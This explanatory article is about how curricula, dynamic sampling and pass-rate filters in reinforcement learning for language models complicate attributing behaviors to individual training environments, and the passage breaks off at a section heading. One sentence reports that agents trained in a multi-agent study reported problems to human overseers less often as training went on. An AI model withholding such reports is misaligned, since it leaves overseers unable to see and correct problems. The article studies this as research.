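# Attributing behavior to reinforcement learning environments when curricula and pass-rate filters choose the tasks

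## What it means to say that a training environment caused a behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. In one variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the score, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running submitted code against tests. An environment is a source of tasks together with its scoring program.

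Large training runs now combine many environments. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a language model whose main reinforcement learning stage used 21 environments, including ones for mathematics, code, puzzles, safety and tool use. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used 147 environments to train teams of cooperating AI agents.

An unexpected behavior in the finished model is hard to trace when there are so many sources of reward. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages on four environments: mathematics, structured data output, a workplace assistant with tools, and multiple-choice questions. None of the four had a reward term for language. On a reading test in Indian languages, the model answered in English 8.7% of the time before this training and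 91.7% of the time afterwards.

To say that one of those environments caused the change is to make a claim about a run that never took place, one with the same training but without that environment. The phrase "the same training" is a problem because of what happens in a single training step.

### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns probabilities to outputs. Each step starts by sampling tasks from several environments in proportions set by a configuration file. For each task, the policy then generates G separate attempts, which form a rollout group. *Nemotron 3 Super* used 256 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, for a total of 4,096 attempts.

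Next, each environment's program scores the attempts on its own tasks, either all-or-nothing or with partial credit. *ZGCM-1* (2026) trained a model for mathematics and web search, giving mathematics answers a binary reward for correctness and code a reward equal to the fraction of tests it passed. Finally, an optimizer changes the policy's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The changed policy then attempts the next batch of tasks.

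The pass rate of a task is the probability that the current policy succeeds on it. If three of eight attempts succeed, the observed pass rate is 3/8. Pass rate depends on both the task and the policy, so it changes during training. The same problem may have a pass rate of 0.1 at step 20 and 0.9 at step 200.

### Why some groups contribute nothing

"Better" and "worse" in that last step need a standard of comparison. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the standard from the group itself. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

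Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and r stands for all G rewards in the group. Apart from some refinements that limit the size of each change, the update is the sum, over all attempts, of the advantage times the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. That gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction, and a negative advantage moves it in the opposite direction.

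Take a group of eight attempts with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success among seven failures. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for each attempt. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, but implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator (Raj and colleagues used one millionth), which makes the advantage zero. Each attempt's gradient is multiplied by its advantage, so the rewards from these eight attempts don't change the policy.

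When every attempt at a task gets the same score, subtracting the group's mean score gives each attempt an advantage of zero, so the reward cannot move the policy on that task. This is true even if the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, omits that division, and groups with identical scores still gave zero. The scores also don't have to be binary, since eight programs that each pass exactly half of their tests have identical scores too. Some runs add a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and that penalty can still move the policy on such a task.

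Uniform groups become a bigger problem as a model improves. In *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the number of tasks that the policy solved on every attempt kept rising during training, so fewer tasks in each batch supplied any gradient. *DAPO* therefore discards uniform groups and draws more tasks until the batch is full, a method it calls dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling is an example of a selection rule, which is any procedure that uses the policy's performance to decide which tasks enter training.

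### Attribution and removal

Attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behavior back to the data that produced it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines the task as predicting how a model would behave if its developers had trained it on a different dataset. The paper gives every training example i a weight wᵢ, where a weight of zero removes the example. A learning algorithm turns the weights into a model, a measurement turns the model into a number, and the composition of the two is a function f(w). Everything else about the training, such as the learning rate, is part of the algorithm and stays fixed. The effect of example i is the difference between f with all weights at one and f with only wᵢ changed to zero.

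Leave-one-out removal applies the same idea to environments by retraining without one of them and comparing the result with the original run. For the model that switched to English, this could mean repeating the training without the structured-output environment and measuring the share of English answers again. If the share stayed near 9%, the environment would look responsible.

Investigators often have to rely on weaker evidence. From early training attempts, Raj and colleagues selected 1,148 groups in which the policy had answered the same task sometimes in Latin script and sometimes in an Indian script. The Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average. The structured-output and workplace environments accounted for 95% of that gap, and mathematics for almost none. This is a good reason to suspect those two environments. But the answers differed in content as well as script,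 and GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the gap in raw reward does not directly measure how strongly training pushed the policy toward Latin script. Raj and colleagues call the result an association.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a better-known investigation, has a similar gap. It traced a fondness for goblins and gremlins in the company's models' metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples that did not use the Nerdy prompt. There is strong evidence that the reward contributed to the behavior, but OpenAI describes no pair of runs that differed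 only in that reward, and its fix removed the reward and filtered the training data together. The fraction of goblin mentions caused by the reward is therefore unknown.

Removing environments one at a time cannot test whether a behavior was caused by the lack of a reward that none of them supplied. Zarov and colleagues found that, in two of three test scenarios, their agents reported problems to human overseers less often as training went on. They suspect that the cause is the lack of any reward for reporting, though their experiments do not isolate it. Testing this would require adding such a reward.

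Where removal applies, it is easiest to interpret when the dataset is fixed. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 labelled photographs and then trains it again without photograph 417. The removal may change what the model learns from the other 9,999 photographs, but those photographs are the same in both runs, so the difference between the two models traces back to photograph 417. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) identifies this as an assumption shared by the standard attribution methods, which take it that perturbing a training point does not change the later training data.

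Chance complicates even this simple case. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same dataset can yield different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary. A single pair of runs may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the photograph. Researchers can fix the sources of randomness, or repeat both runs and compare averages. Repeating runs is expensive for large models, but it reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

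### The two routes

Reinforcement learning with a selection rule breaks the assumption, and more runs do not fix the problem. An environment can affect the final model directly, through parameter updates based on the rewards the policy receives on its tasks. It can also affect the final model indirectly, by changing which other tasks the selection rule admits. Updates from the environment change the policy's pass rates on tasks in other environments, and the rule selects tasks based on those pass rates.

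An invented example shows how far this can mislead. A run has three environments with equal shares. The first rewards the model for putting its final answer in a box. The second sets mathematics problems, and its scoring program reads only boxed answers. The third asks for structured data and, as a side effect, pushes the model towards English. A filter discards groups of attempts that all receive the same score and replaces them with other tasks. In the full run, the model soon learns to box its answers, its mathematics answers begin to score, and mathematics takes up a substantial share of each batch.

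Without the boxing environment, the policy fails nearly every mathematics problem for much of the run because the scoring program finds no box to read. The filter discards those groups, and structured-data tasks replace them. The resulting model has had far more training on structured data and answers more questions in English. Someone who only compared the two runs would conclude that the boxing environment keeps the model from slipping into English, although nothing in its tasks or rewards concerns language.

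That comparison correctly measures what happens when one deletes the environment and lets the rest of the system respond, but it does not isolate the effect of the environment's own tasks on the policy. Repeating the experiment with fifty random seeds would give a very precise estimate of that effect combined with the effect of the change in selection. The combined effect can be near zero even when the environment influences a behavior, because its own updates may push the behavior up while the change in selection pushes it down.

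A training environment can affect which tasks are selected from other environments when the selection rule depends on the policy as it changes during training. A filter applied only before training doesn't have this effect. For example, before reinforcement learning began, *Nemotron 3 Super* removed tasks that the model already answered correctly every time. If two runs start from the same model and use the same filtered list, leaving an environment out of one run doesn't change which tasks are available from the other environments.

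### Why the configuration does not reveal it

The update depends on each environment's trained share, its proportion of the groups that enter the batch after selection. The training configuration, where people will probably look first to learn what a model trained on, gives only the nominal share, the environment's proportion of the tasks as written. In the invented example, the second run's configuration would list mathematics and structured data at one half each, while the batches held mostly structured data.

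Raj and colleagues are unusually frank about this. For a second run, which added an environment for instruction following in Indian languages, they list the input mixture as 40.5% mathematics, 20.8% Indian-language instructions, 12.6% structured outputs, and smaller shares of other tasks, down to 4.5% multiple choice. They warn that the training proportions can differ because their system discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, but they do not report the actual training proportions.

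*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a task's share of the training batches can differ from its assigned weight. The researchers trained a small language model on three kinds of puzzle: Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target; Zebra, a family of logic puzzles; and ARC, which asks for the rule behind a few examples. ARC tasks produced uniform groups much more often than Zebra tasks did, so ARC took up less of the training batches than its assigned weight called for. The researchers had to build a special sampler to restore the intended proportions.

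Their experiment shows that equal weights can lead to unequal training, but it does not measure how removing Countdown would change ARC's share. We can infer an effect, since the frequency of uniform groups depends on the policy, and the policy depends on every environment in the run. The size of the effect will vary from run to run. *Nemotron 3 Super* gives reason to expect that some of these dependencies are large. It reports severe losses on other benchmarks when the developers trained on a single environment, and stable gains when they trained on all of them together.

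### Different tasks and different attempts

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so changing the policy at step 50 changes its attempts at step 51, even on the same tasks. This effect is easy to confuse with the selection route, but it is more general. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, point out that every record in such training both updates the policy and shapes later data, which already violates the fixed-dataset assumption. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, divide the consequences of removing a training sample into an optimization effect, which passes through later parameter updates, and a sampling effect, which passes through later data. They compared the two effects on simulated walking robots, each with a single task, so a selection rule would have had no tasks to choose between.

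Removing an environment can change how the policy performs on the remaining tasks without changing when those tasks come up. In a run with no selection rule, a schedule written in advance lists the tasks for each step. If one environment is removed and the rest of the schedule is left as it was, problem 417 still comes up at step 51. The policy may now fail all eight attempts at it, where it passed three in the original run. That group of attempts would then contribute nothing to the update, but no other task would replace it. With a filter that replaces groups in which every attempt gets the same result, the failure on problem 417 would bring another problem into the batch, perhaps from a different environment, and the schedule would differ from then on.

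If the task schedule is unchanged but the policy's attempts differ, that difference is therefore a later consequence of the environment's own updates and should be grouped with them. Such differences occur in any run where the policy generates its own data, even with the selection rule switched off. An investigator still has to choose between keeping the later data as logged (replay) and having the changed policy generate it again (recollection). That choice is separate from how to treat the selection rule, because an experimenter can have the policy generate every attempt again while holding the list of tasks fixed.

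## How pass-rate filters let one environment change another's share of training

A pass-rate filter uses only the policy's scores, regardless of environment, but it can still move hundreds of places in a batch from one environment to another.

### How dynamic sampling fills a batch

The dynamic sampling in *DAPO* works on batches of 512 tasks with 16 attempts each. One training step runs as follows:

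1. The system draws tasks at random from the training pool, and the policy makes G attempts at each, which a program marks right or wrong.
2. The system discards every group whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and puts the remaining groups in a buffer.
3. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, the system goes back to the first step and draws more tasks. The policy does not change in the meantime.
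4. Once the buffer is full, the system updates the policy.

The number of groups the policy has to generate to fill a fixed-size training batch depends on how many survive the filter. If 60% survive, a full batch takes about 853 groups. Generating a discarded group takes as much compute as generating one that is kept. Even so, *DAPO* reports a slightly shorter training time with the filter, because the run needed fewer steps to reach the same performance.

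The test in the second step counts correct answers, which is slightly different from checking whether the rewards vary. *DAPO* also penalizes overlong answers, so a group of correct answers can have unequal rewards, but the filter still discards it. Ramesh and colleagues used both kinds of test. Their puzzles gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. In a three-task experiment, they discarded every group without a correct answer. In a nine-task experiment, they kept any group with unequal rewards. Under the second test, a group with no correct answer can enter the batch if only some of its attempts have the right format, and the policy can then learn only formatting from that group. An investigator should find out which test a run used, since under the second test an environment can fill places in the batch even if the policy solves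 none of its tasks.

Evidence that dynamic sampling improves the final model is mixed. In *DAPO*, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50% when the developers added it. It was the last of several changes added in sequence, so the eight points measure its effect on top of the others. *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) found a small loss. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% on four mathematics tests without the filter and 70.6% with it, and almost all of the gap came from AIME. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a small gain on a similar model, from 45.3% to 45.9%.

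Xiong and colleagues also describe a bias in the method. With a fixed number of attempts per task, the attempts usually all fail on a hard task and all pass on an easy one, so the filter shifts training toward tasks of medium difficulty. They object to this bias because of its effect on learning, but in a run with several environments it also determines how much training each environment receives.

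### Narrower bands of pass rates

Some filters also discard groups in which nearly all attempts are correct or nearly all are wrong. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) keep a group only if its observed pass rate lies between a lower and an upper threshold. With 16 attempts, a band from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps groups with 5 to 11 correct answers. As in dynamic sampling, the system keeps generating groups until the batch is full.

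They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared balanced pass-rate bands, which are symmetric around 0.5, with skewed ones, which excluded only the easy tasks or only the hard ones. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Observed pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 26.3 |
| Between 0 and 1, excluding both | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
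| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Skewed bands (six settings) | 23.8 to 25.9 |

The order was the same for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the gaps were smaller. It scored 39.6 without a filter, 39.9 with uniform groups removed, and 41.8 with the filter that kept pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7.

Some of these differences are probably noise. One skewed setting discarded only the groups in which every attempt failed, which carry no signal about correctness, and replaced them with others. That should have helped, if anything, but the score fell from 26.3 to 24.9. The run also rewarded format and language, so the model may have learned something from the discarded groups. The drop could also be chance. The smaller model's AIME scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, as expected from a 30-question test, so a single question shifts the five-test average by 0.7.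 The steady rise across the balanced bands is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer tasks with intermediate pass rates. They compare the initial policy with the one that best trades reward on a task against a penalty of strength β for drifting from the initial policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, where p is the task's pass rate. For large β, its leading term is p(1 − p)/2β², which peaks at p = 0.5. They state that the divergence is always at least as large as this expression, but at p = 0.9 and β = 1 the divergence is 0.035 and the expression gives 0.045. The case for intermediate pass rates therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

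They kept the batches selected by the pass-rate band from 0.2 to 0.8 and had other versions of the model attempt them. The policy in training failed about half of its attempts throughout. The models from before training and from the end of it both failed more and more often on successive batches, so the later batches contained harder tasks. As the policy improved, the filter selected harder tasks, and a policy that had improved more slowly would have trained on different ones.

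### From pass rates to shares of the batch

The size of the effect between environments follows from a short calculation. Take one task with pass rate p, and suppose that the G attempts at it are independent. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group survives in every other case, so its admission probability under dynamic sampling is

a = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

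Now let qᵢ be the nominal share of environment i and aᵢ its admission probability. Of all the candidate groups, a fraction qᵢ comes from environment i, and a fraction aᵢ of those survive. Refilling continues until the batch is full, so the batch divides in proportion to the survivors. The trained share is

sᵢ = qᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼaⱼ

where the sum runs over all the environments in the run.

In a simplified example, three environments have equal nominal shares, each task gets eight attempts, and a batch contains 512 groups. All tasks within an environment have the same pass rate.

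| Environment | Pass rate | Admission probability | Groups with all three | Groups without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.992 | 297 (58%) | – |
| B | 0.9 | 0.570 | 170 (33%) | 406 (79%) |
| C | 0.02 | 0.149 | 45 (9%) | 106 (21%) |

The configuration file gives each environment a third of the tasks, but A has more than six times as many groups in the batch as C.

An environment's share of training here means its share of groups, but groups can differ in how much they affect the update. *DAPO*, for example, gives every token in a batch the same weight, so an environment that calls for long answers affects the update more than one with the same number of groups but shorter answers.

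### Competition for places and transfer of skill

Suppose an investigator removes A and the pass rates of B and C stay the same. C goes from about 45 groups per batch to 106, a factor of 2.4. Without a filter, it would have gone from 171 to 256, a factor of 1.5. In general, if the removed environment had trained share s, the number of groups from every other environment grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Without filtering, the factor is 1/(1 − q), where q is the removed environment's nominal share. The extra growth occurs because A's groups nearly always survived the filter, so A held more places in the batch than the configuration gave it, and removing A frees all of them for B and C.

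The run without A also generates more candidate groups to fill a batch, about 1,425 with only B and C compared with about 898 with all three environments.

A affects C's share through transfer of skill as well as through competition. Suppose training on A taught the policy something useful for C, such as how to lay out a calculation, and C's pass rate was 0.10 with A in the run and 0.02 without it. At a pass rate of 0.10, C's admission probability is 0.570. C has about 137 groups per batch with A present and 106 after A is removed. Removing A now lowers C's count, although it frees as many nominal places as before.

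The two effects can also cancel. If A lifts C's pass rate to about 0.064, C has about 106 groups per batch in both runs. Someone comparing the logs would see the same count and might conclude that the filter played no part.

The strength of the competition depends on the filter's design. With 16 attempts per task instead of eight, more of the easy and hard tasks produce a mixed group, meaning one with both passes and failures. A's share falls to 48%, and removing A multiplies the number of C's groups by 1.9. As the number of attempts grows, every task with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 becomes almost certain to get through the filter, and the factor approaches 1.5, its value without a filter.

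A narrower band has the opposite effect. Suppose the filter keeps groups with observed pass rates from 0.25 to 0.75, which means two to six passes in eight attempts. The binomial probability of admission is then 0.930 for A, 0.187 for B and 0.010 for C, and A fills 82% of the batch. Removing A takes C from about 5 groups to 27, a factor of 5.7. It also raises the number of candidate groups needed to fill a batch from about 1,360 to about 5,190. Within a single domain, Bae and colleagues found that a band from 0.4 to 0.6 needed the fewest updates to overtake unfiltered training, but filling each batch took so many attempts that the run as a whole was slow.

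These figures describe a single step with given pass rates. Over a whole run, the differences can build up from batch to batch.

### Filtering without refilling

A system can also discard uniform groups and train on whatever is left. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026), each step started with 256 groups of eight attempts, and the batch shrank to the groups with mixed results.

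Without refilling, a group discarded from one environment is no longer replaced by a group from another. In the example, 512 candidates would leave about 169 groups from A, 97 from B and 25 from C, or about 292 in all. If the investigator removes A and divides the 512 candidates between B and C, C has about 38 groups, 1.5 times as many as before. C's count would grow by the same factor in a run with no filter.

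The effect on the gradient may differ, because it also depends on how the system averages. Many systems divide the summed gradient by the number of groups they train on. C then supplies 25 of 292 groups before the removal and 38 of 184 after it, so its share of the average rises from 9% to 21%, the same as with refilling. Dividing by the original 512 would avoid this in theory, since each surviving group would keep the same weight. But common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely undoes a change in overall scale. C would still supply a larger part of what the policy learned in that step.

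Uniform groups have zero advantages, so leaving them in the batch has much the same effect as dividing by 512. GRPO without a filter can therefore have a weaker form of the same coupling. Refilling strengthens the coupling by changing the actual number of groups, so C's tasks come up more often and the policy works through them sooner.

### How often real groups are mixed

The admission probabilities in the example are invented, but Yoo and colleagues measured real ones for four sizes of Qwen3 language model, with eight attempts per task on a large set of mathematics problems. The first column below comes from 5,000 problems before any reinforcement learning. The other columns are averages over the first 200 steps of ordinary GRPO training and cover only the three smaller models.

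| Model size (parameters) | Mixed before training | Mixed during training | All right during training | All wrong during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 25.7% | 34% | 5% | 61% |
| 1.7 billion | 36.7% | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 50.5% | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| 8 billion | 61.4% | – | – | – |

On the same problems, the same filter admits less than half as many groups from the smallest model as from the largest. If these problems were one environment among several, that environment's share of training would probably change with model size. An ablation on a small model could then misjudge how much the environments affect each other's share in the full-size run.

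The 4-billion-parameter model also shows that the fraction of mixed groups can stay steady while the problems that produce them change. That fraction was 50.5% before training and averaged 49% during it. Over the same period, the all-wrong fraction fell from about 50% to 30%, and the all-right fraction rose from zero to 21%. Many problems that had been too hard began to give mixed groups, while others became too easy to give them. This change would not be visible in a log that recorded only the fraction of surviving groups.

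An environment's admission probability is the average of a over its tasks, and putting the average pass rate into the formula overestimates it. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved an average of 1.88 of eight attempts, a pass rate of 0.235. For a single task with that pass rate, the formula gives an admission probability of 0.88, but only 61.4% of the groups were mixed, because the average combined many problems that the model never solved with others that it solved often. If a model always solves half of an environment's tasks and never solves the other half, the average pass rate is 0.5, but the environment never contributes a group.

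A larger group is more likely to include both successes and failures on tasks the model almost always or almost never solves. For a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues found that every attempt was correct in 35.3% of groups with four attempts per task and in 10.2% of groups with 256. Many tasks that look mastered in a small group therefore still produce some failures. This makes group size part of the selection rule, and two runs that differ only in group size will divide their batches differently among environments.

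### What happens when the policy masters an environment

The admission probability is highest at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls toward zero on both sides. As the policy gets better at an environment, that environment therefore gains places until its pass rate reaches 0.5 and loses them after that.

If the policy's pass rate on environment B in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, B's admission probability falls from 0.570 to 0.077. B shrinks from 170 groups per batch to about 32, and most of its places go to A. The policy now trains mainly on A, and if those updates damage what it learned from B, its pass rate on B begins to fall. If that rate returns to 0.9, B is back to 170 groups. The filter thus cuts an environment's training when the policy has mastered it and restores it when the policy forgets. This recovery depends on B's tasks remaining in the pool, where the policy keeps attempting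 them, so it can't happen under a rule that permanently removes mastered tasks.

When C's pass rate is already low, forgetting reinforces itself. If the pass rate falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the filter keeps about 5 of C's groups instead of 45, which leaves very little training on C to reverse the decline. Training in another environment that teaches a related skill can still raise C's pass rate, and C's share then grows again.

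Ramesh and colleagues have evidence for the forgetting half of the cycle above. They trained a model on three families of puzzles in sequence, with 240 steps per family, in two different orders. Accuracy on the earlier families declined once training moved on, by an amount that depended on the order. The experiment does not show the recovery, because the schedule was fixed and the filter could not bring the earlier puzzles back. The recovery follows from the formula, provided that new training on the environment restores the lost skill.

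For attribution, this makes an environment's trained share at one moment a poor summary of its part in a run. B might make up 6% of the batch at the end of training after making up a third of it for hundreds of steps. Removing another environment can also change when B's share falls, and so how much training on B the policy receives in total.

### Restoring the intended shares

Ramesh and colleagues wanted to make a model reliable on its weakest task, but uneven filtering made this harder. During training, their method, MT-GRPO, raises the weight of task families on which the policy earns low reward or has stopped improving. A parameter λ sets how much the low reward counts. MT-GRPO also uses a ratio-preserving sampler to make the batch match these weights.

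In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 720 steps on the Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles. With the adaptive weights but not the sampler, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 0.45 of the groups that passed the filter.

The size of this gap is surprising, because the experiment used 72 attempts per task. All 72 are likely to fail only if the task's pass rate is below about 1%, so the policy must have been almost unable to solve many of the ARC puzzles, at least for part of the run. The large groups also explain why Countdown kept a large part of the batch under ordinary dynamic sampling even after the model became good at it. At a pass rate of 0.95, a group of 72 attempts still has a 97.5% chance of including a failure.

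The sampler builds each batch of B groups as follows:

1. It draws a target number of groups for each family at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. It estimates from earlier steps what fraction ρ of each family's groups the filter discards, and multiplies that family's sampling weight by 1/(1 − ρ), up to a limit of 5.
3. It draws 3B tasks with these adjusted weights, has the policy attempt them, and discards the uniform groups.
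4. If a family is short of its target, it draws another 3B tasks, favoring the families with the largest shortfall. It repeats this for at most ten rounds in the three-family experiment, and two in a larger one.
5. It keeps the target number from each family. If some family is still short, surplus groups from the others fill the gap.

For environments A, B and C, the second step would multiply C's weight by 6.7, but the limit would hold the multiplier to 5. The first round would then yield about 148 of the 171 groups needed from C, and a second round would easily supply the rest. Even with perfect planning, equal shares require about 1,615 candidate groups per batch, compared with 898 for plain dynamic sampling, because so few of C's groups pass the filter.

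Steps took about 10% longer on average with MT-GRPO than with dynamic sampling (727 seconds versus 659). When the three families had equal weights, the sampler kept each close to a third of the batch.

The next table separates the two parts of the method in the three-family experiment. "Worst" is the model's lowest accuracy on any one family.

| Weights | How the batch was filled | Worst | Average |
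|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ordinary GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Adaptive | Ordinary GRPO | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| Equal | Dynamic sampling | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Equal | Ratio-preserving sampler | 54.6% | 68.9% |

With adaptive weights and the sampler together, the worst family reached 58.8%.

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the shares. Both conditions use equal weights and discard uniform groups, and they differ mainly in whether the surviving groups match the weights. The sampler's advantage is 2.0 points on the worst family and 3.7 on average. Each family had only 200 test questions, so two points is four questions, and the result is suggestive at most. The effect on the batch's composition is much clearer. When the researchers kept the adaptive weights, the filter and the refilling but dropped the requirement to match the weights, the method raised ARC's average weight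 from 0.43 to 0.63 to compensate. ARC's share of the batch still fell from 0.43 to 0.36, and accuracy on ARC fell from 64.8% to 62.4%.

Two further experiments tested the whole method on more varied tasks. The first used easy, medium and hard versions of the three puzzles, for nine tasks. Accuracy on the worst task reached 46.3%, about 16 points above ordinary GRPO and 6 above dynamic sampling, but the λ setting that achieved this lowered average accuracy. The second trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, ARC and science questions, and reached a worst-task accuracy of 37.6%, versus 25.0% for dynamic sampling and 15.0% for ordinary GRPO. Because these gains come from the adaptive weights and the sampler together, they do not isolate the effect of the training shares.

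Fixed sampling weights are useful in an ablation because they make the change in the remaining environments' shares predictable. Removing one of three equally weighted environments raises each of the others from a third of the batch to a half, whatever their pass rates, as long as the sampler meets its targets. Adaptive weights lack this advantage because they depend on the policy's rewards and will change when an environment is missing. Even fixed weights control only how many groups come from each environment. Which ARC puzzles enter the batch still depends on which ones the policy sometimes solves, and another environment can change that.

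## How replay, difficulty control and bandit curricula carry an environment's influence forward

The filter in *DAPO* selects each rollout group using only that group's own scores and keeps no record of them. Many other selection rules keep a record, such as a score for every task, a difficulty setting for every environment, or a list of problems the policy has finished with. Through this record, a change in performance that lasts a few steps can affect which tasks are chosen much later, even after the policy's pass rates have returned to what they were.

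### Prioritized level replay

An influential rule of this kind comes from research on game-playing agents. Many research games use a program to generate a different level from each random seed, the program's starting number. Researchers usually picked training levels uniformly at random. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021) proposed returning more often to levels the policy could still learn from.

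Before each episode (one play of a level), the system chooses between an unseen level and replaying one it has already seen. In the main experiments, the probability of a replay equalled the fraction of training levels already seen. The current policy plays a replayed level afresh, so this kind of replay differs from the replay counterfactual, which keeps logged data.

After each episode the system gives the level a score based on how badly it predicted the rewards. Alongside the policy, the training algorithm fits a value function V, which predicts the reward still to come from each state of the game. The prediction error at time t is

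δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, sₜ is the state, and γ discounts later rewards. The level's score is the average size of these errors over an episode of T steps:

S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

The constant λ sets how quickly the errors at later steps lose weight. Jiang and colleagues expected high scores on levels at the limit of the policy's ability, which it solves only some of the time. On a level far beyond its ability, the policy fails every time and V learns to predict the failure, so the error is small.

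The system ranks the levels from the highest score to the lowest and replays level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · rank(Sᵢ)^(−1/β) / Σⱼ rank(Sⱼ)^(−1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The temperature β controls how strongly sampling favors top-ranked levels. In the second term, c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode in which level i was last sampled, so the term favors levels that haven't been sampled recently. Each score reflects the policy at the time the level was last sampled, so an old score may be wrong. The main version keeps a score for every level seen, while an extension for unlimited levels keeps only a fixed-size buffer of the highest-scoring ones.

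The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 games, and the policy trained on 200 levels of each. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the average return on unseen levels was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. BigFish, where the return nearly tripled, accounts for about 12 of those 28 points. Gains appeared only when scores and staleness both influenced which levels were chosen.

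Jiang and colleagues also trained on mazes with known difficulty levels. Their method moved toward harder mazes over time without access to the difficulty labels. In one set of mazes, it took about 4,000 updates to find a useful progression. Anything that led it to find that progression sooner would also have changed what the policy trained on afterwards.

### What removing one level does to the ranking

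At a temperature of β = 0.1, the exponent in the formula is −10, so a level's weight falls as the tenth power of its rank. The table gives the score-based probabilities for 200 levels at β = 0.1 and β = 1.

| Rank | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.90% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.0017% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.7% |

If an investigator removes the top level at β = 0.1, the second level's score-based probability rises from 0.098% to 99.9%, a factor of 1,024. At β = 1, the same removal only doubles that probability.

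The staleness term limits this at the lower end. With ρ = 0.1, it accounts for 10% of replays, so a level of average staleness has a probability of at least 0.05% whatever its rank. Counting both terms, the second level's probability still rises by a factor of 650, from about 0.14% to about 90%.

Rescoring reduces the effect more. Each replay of the top level produces a new score, and as the value function learns to predict that level, its score drops below the next one's. The levels therefore take turns ranking first. Removing one mostly makes the others' turns come sooner, and over a long run the number of times each comes up changes by far less than a factor of 650.

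A wrong score lasts longer when the level ranks low. If the staleness term supplies 10% of replays, spread across 200 levels, each low-ranked level comes up about once every 2,000 episodes. Suppose another environment briefly disrupts a skill, so the policy fails a level outright and the level's score drops. The skill may return within 50 episodes, but the level keeps its low rank until its next replay.

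The choice of level depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking all scores in proportion has no effect, while a tiny change that swaps the top two levels has a large effect. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each game, so they could not observe this between environments. The same would be true of any system that ranked tasks from several environments together.

### Replay in current systems

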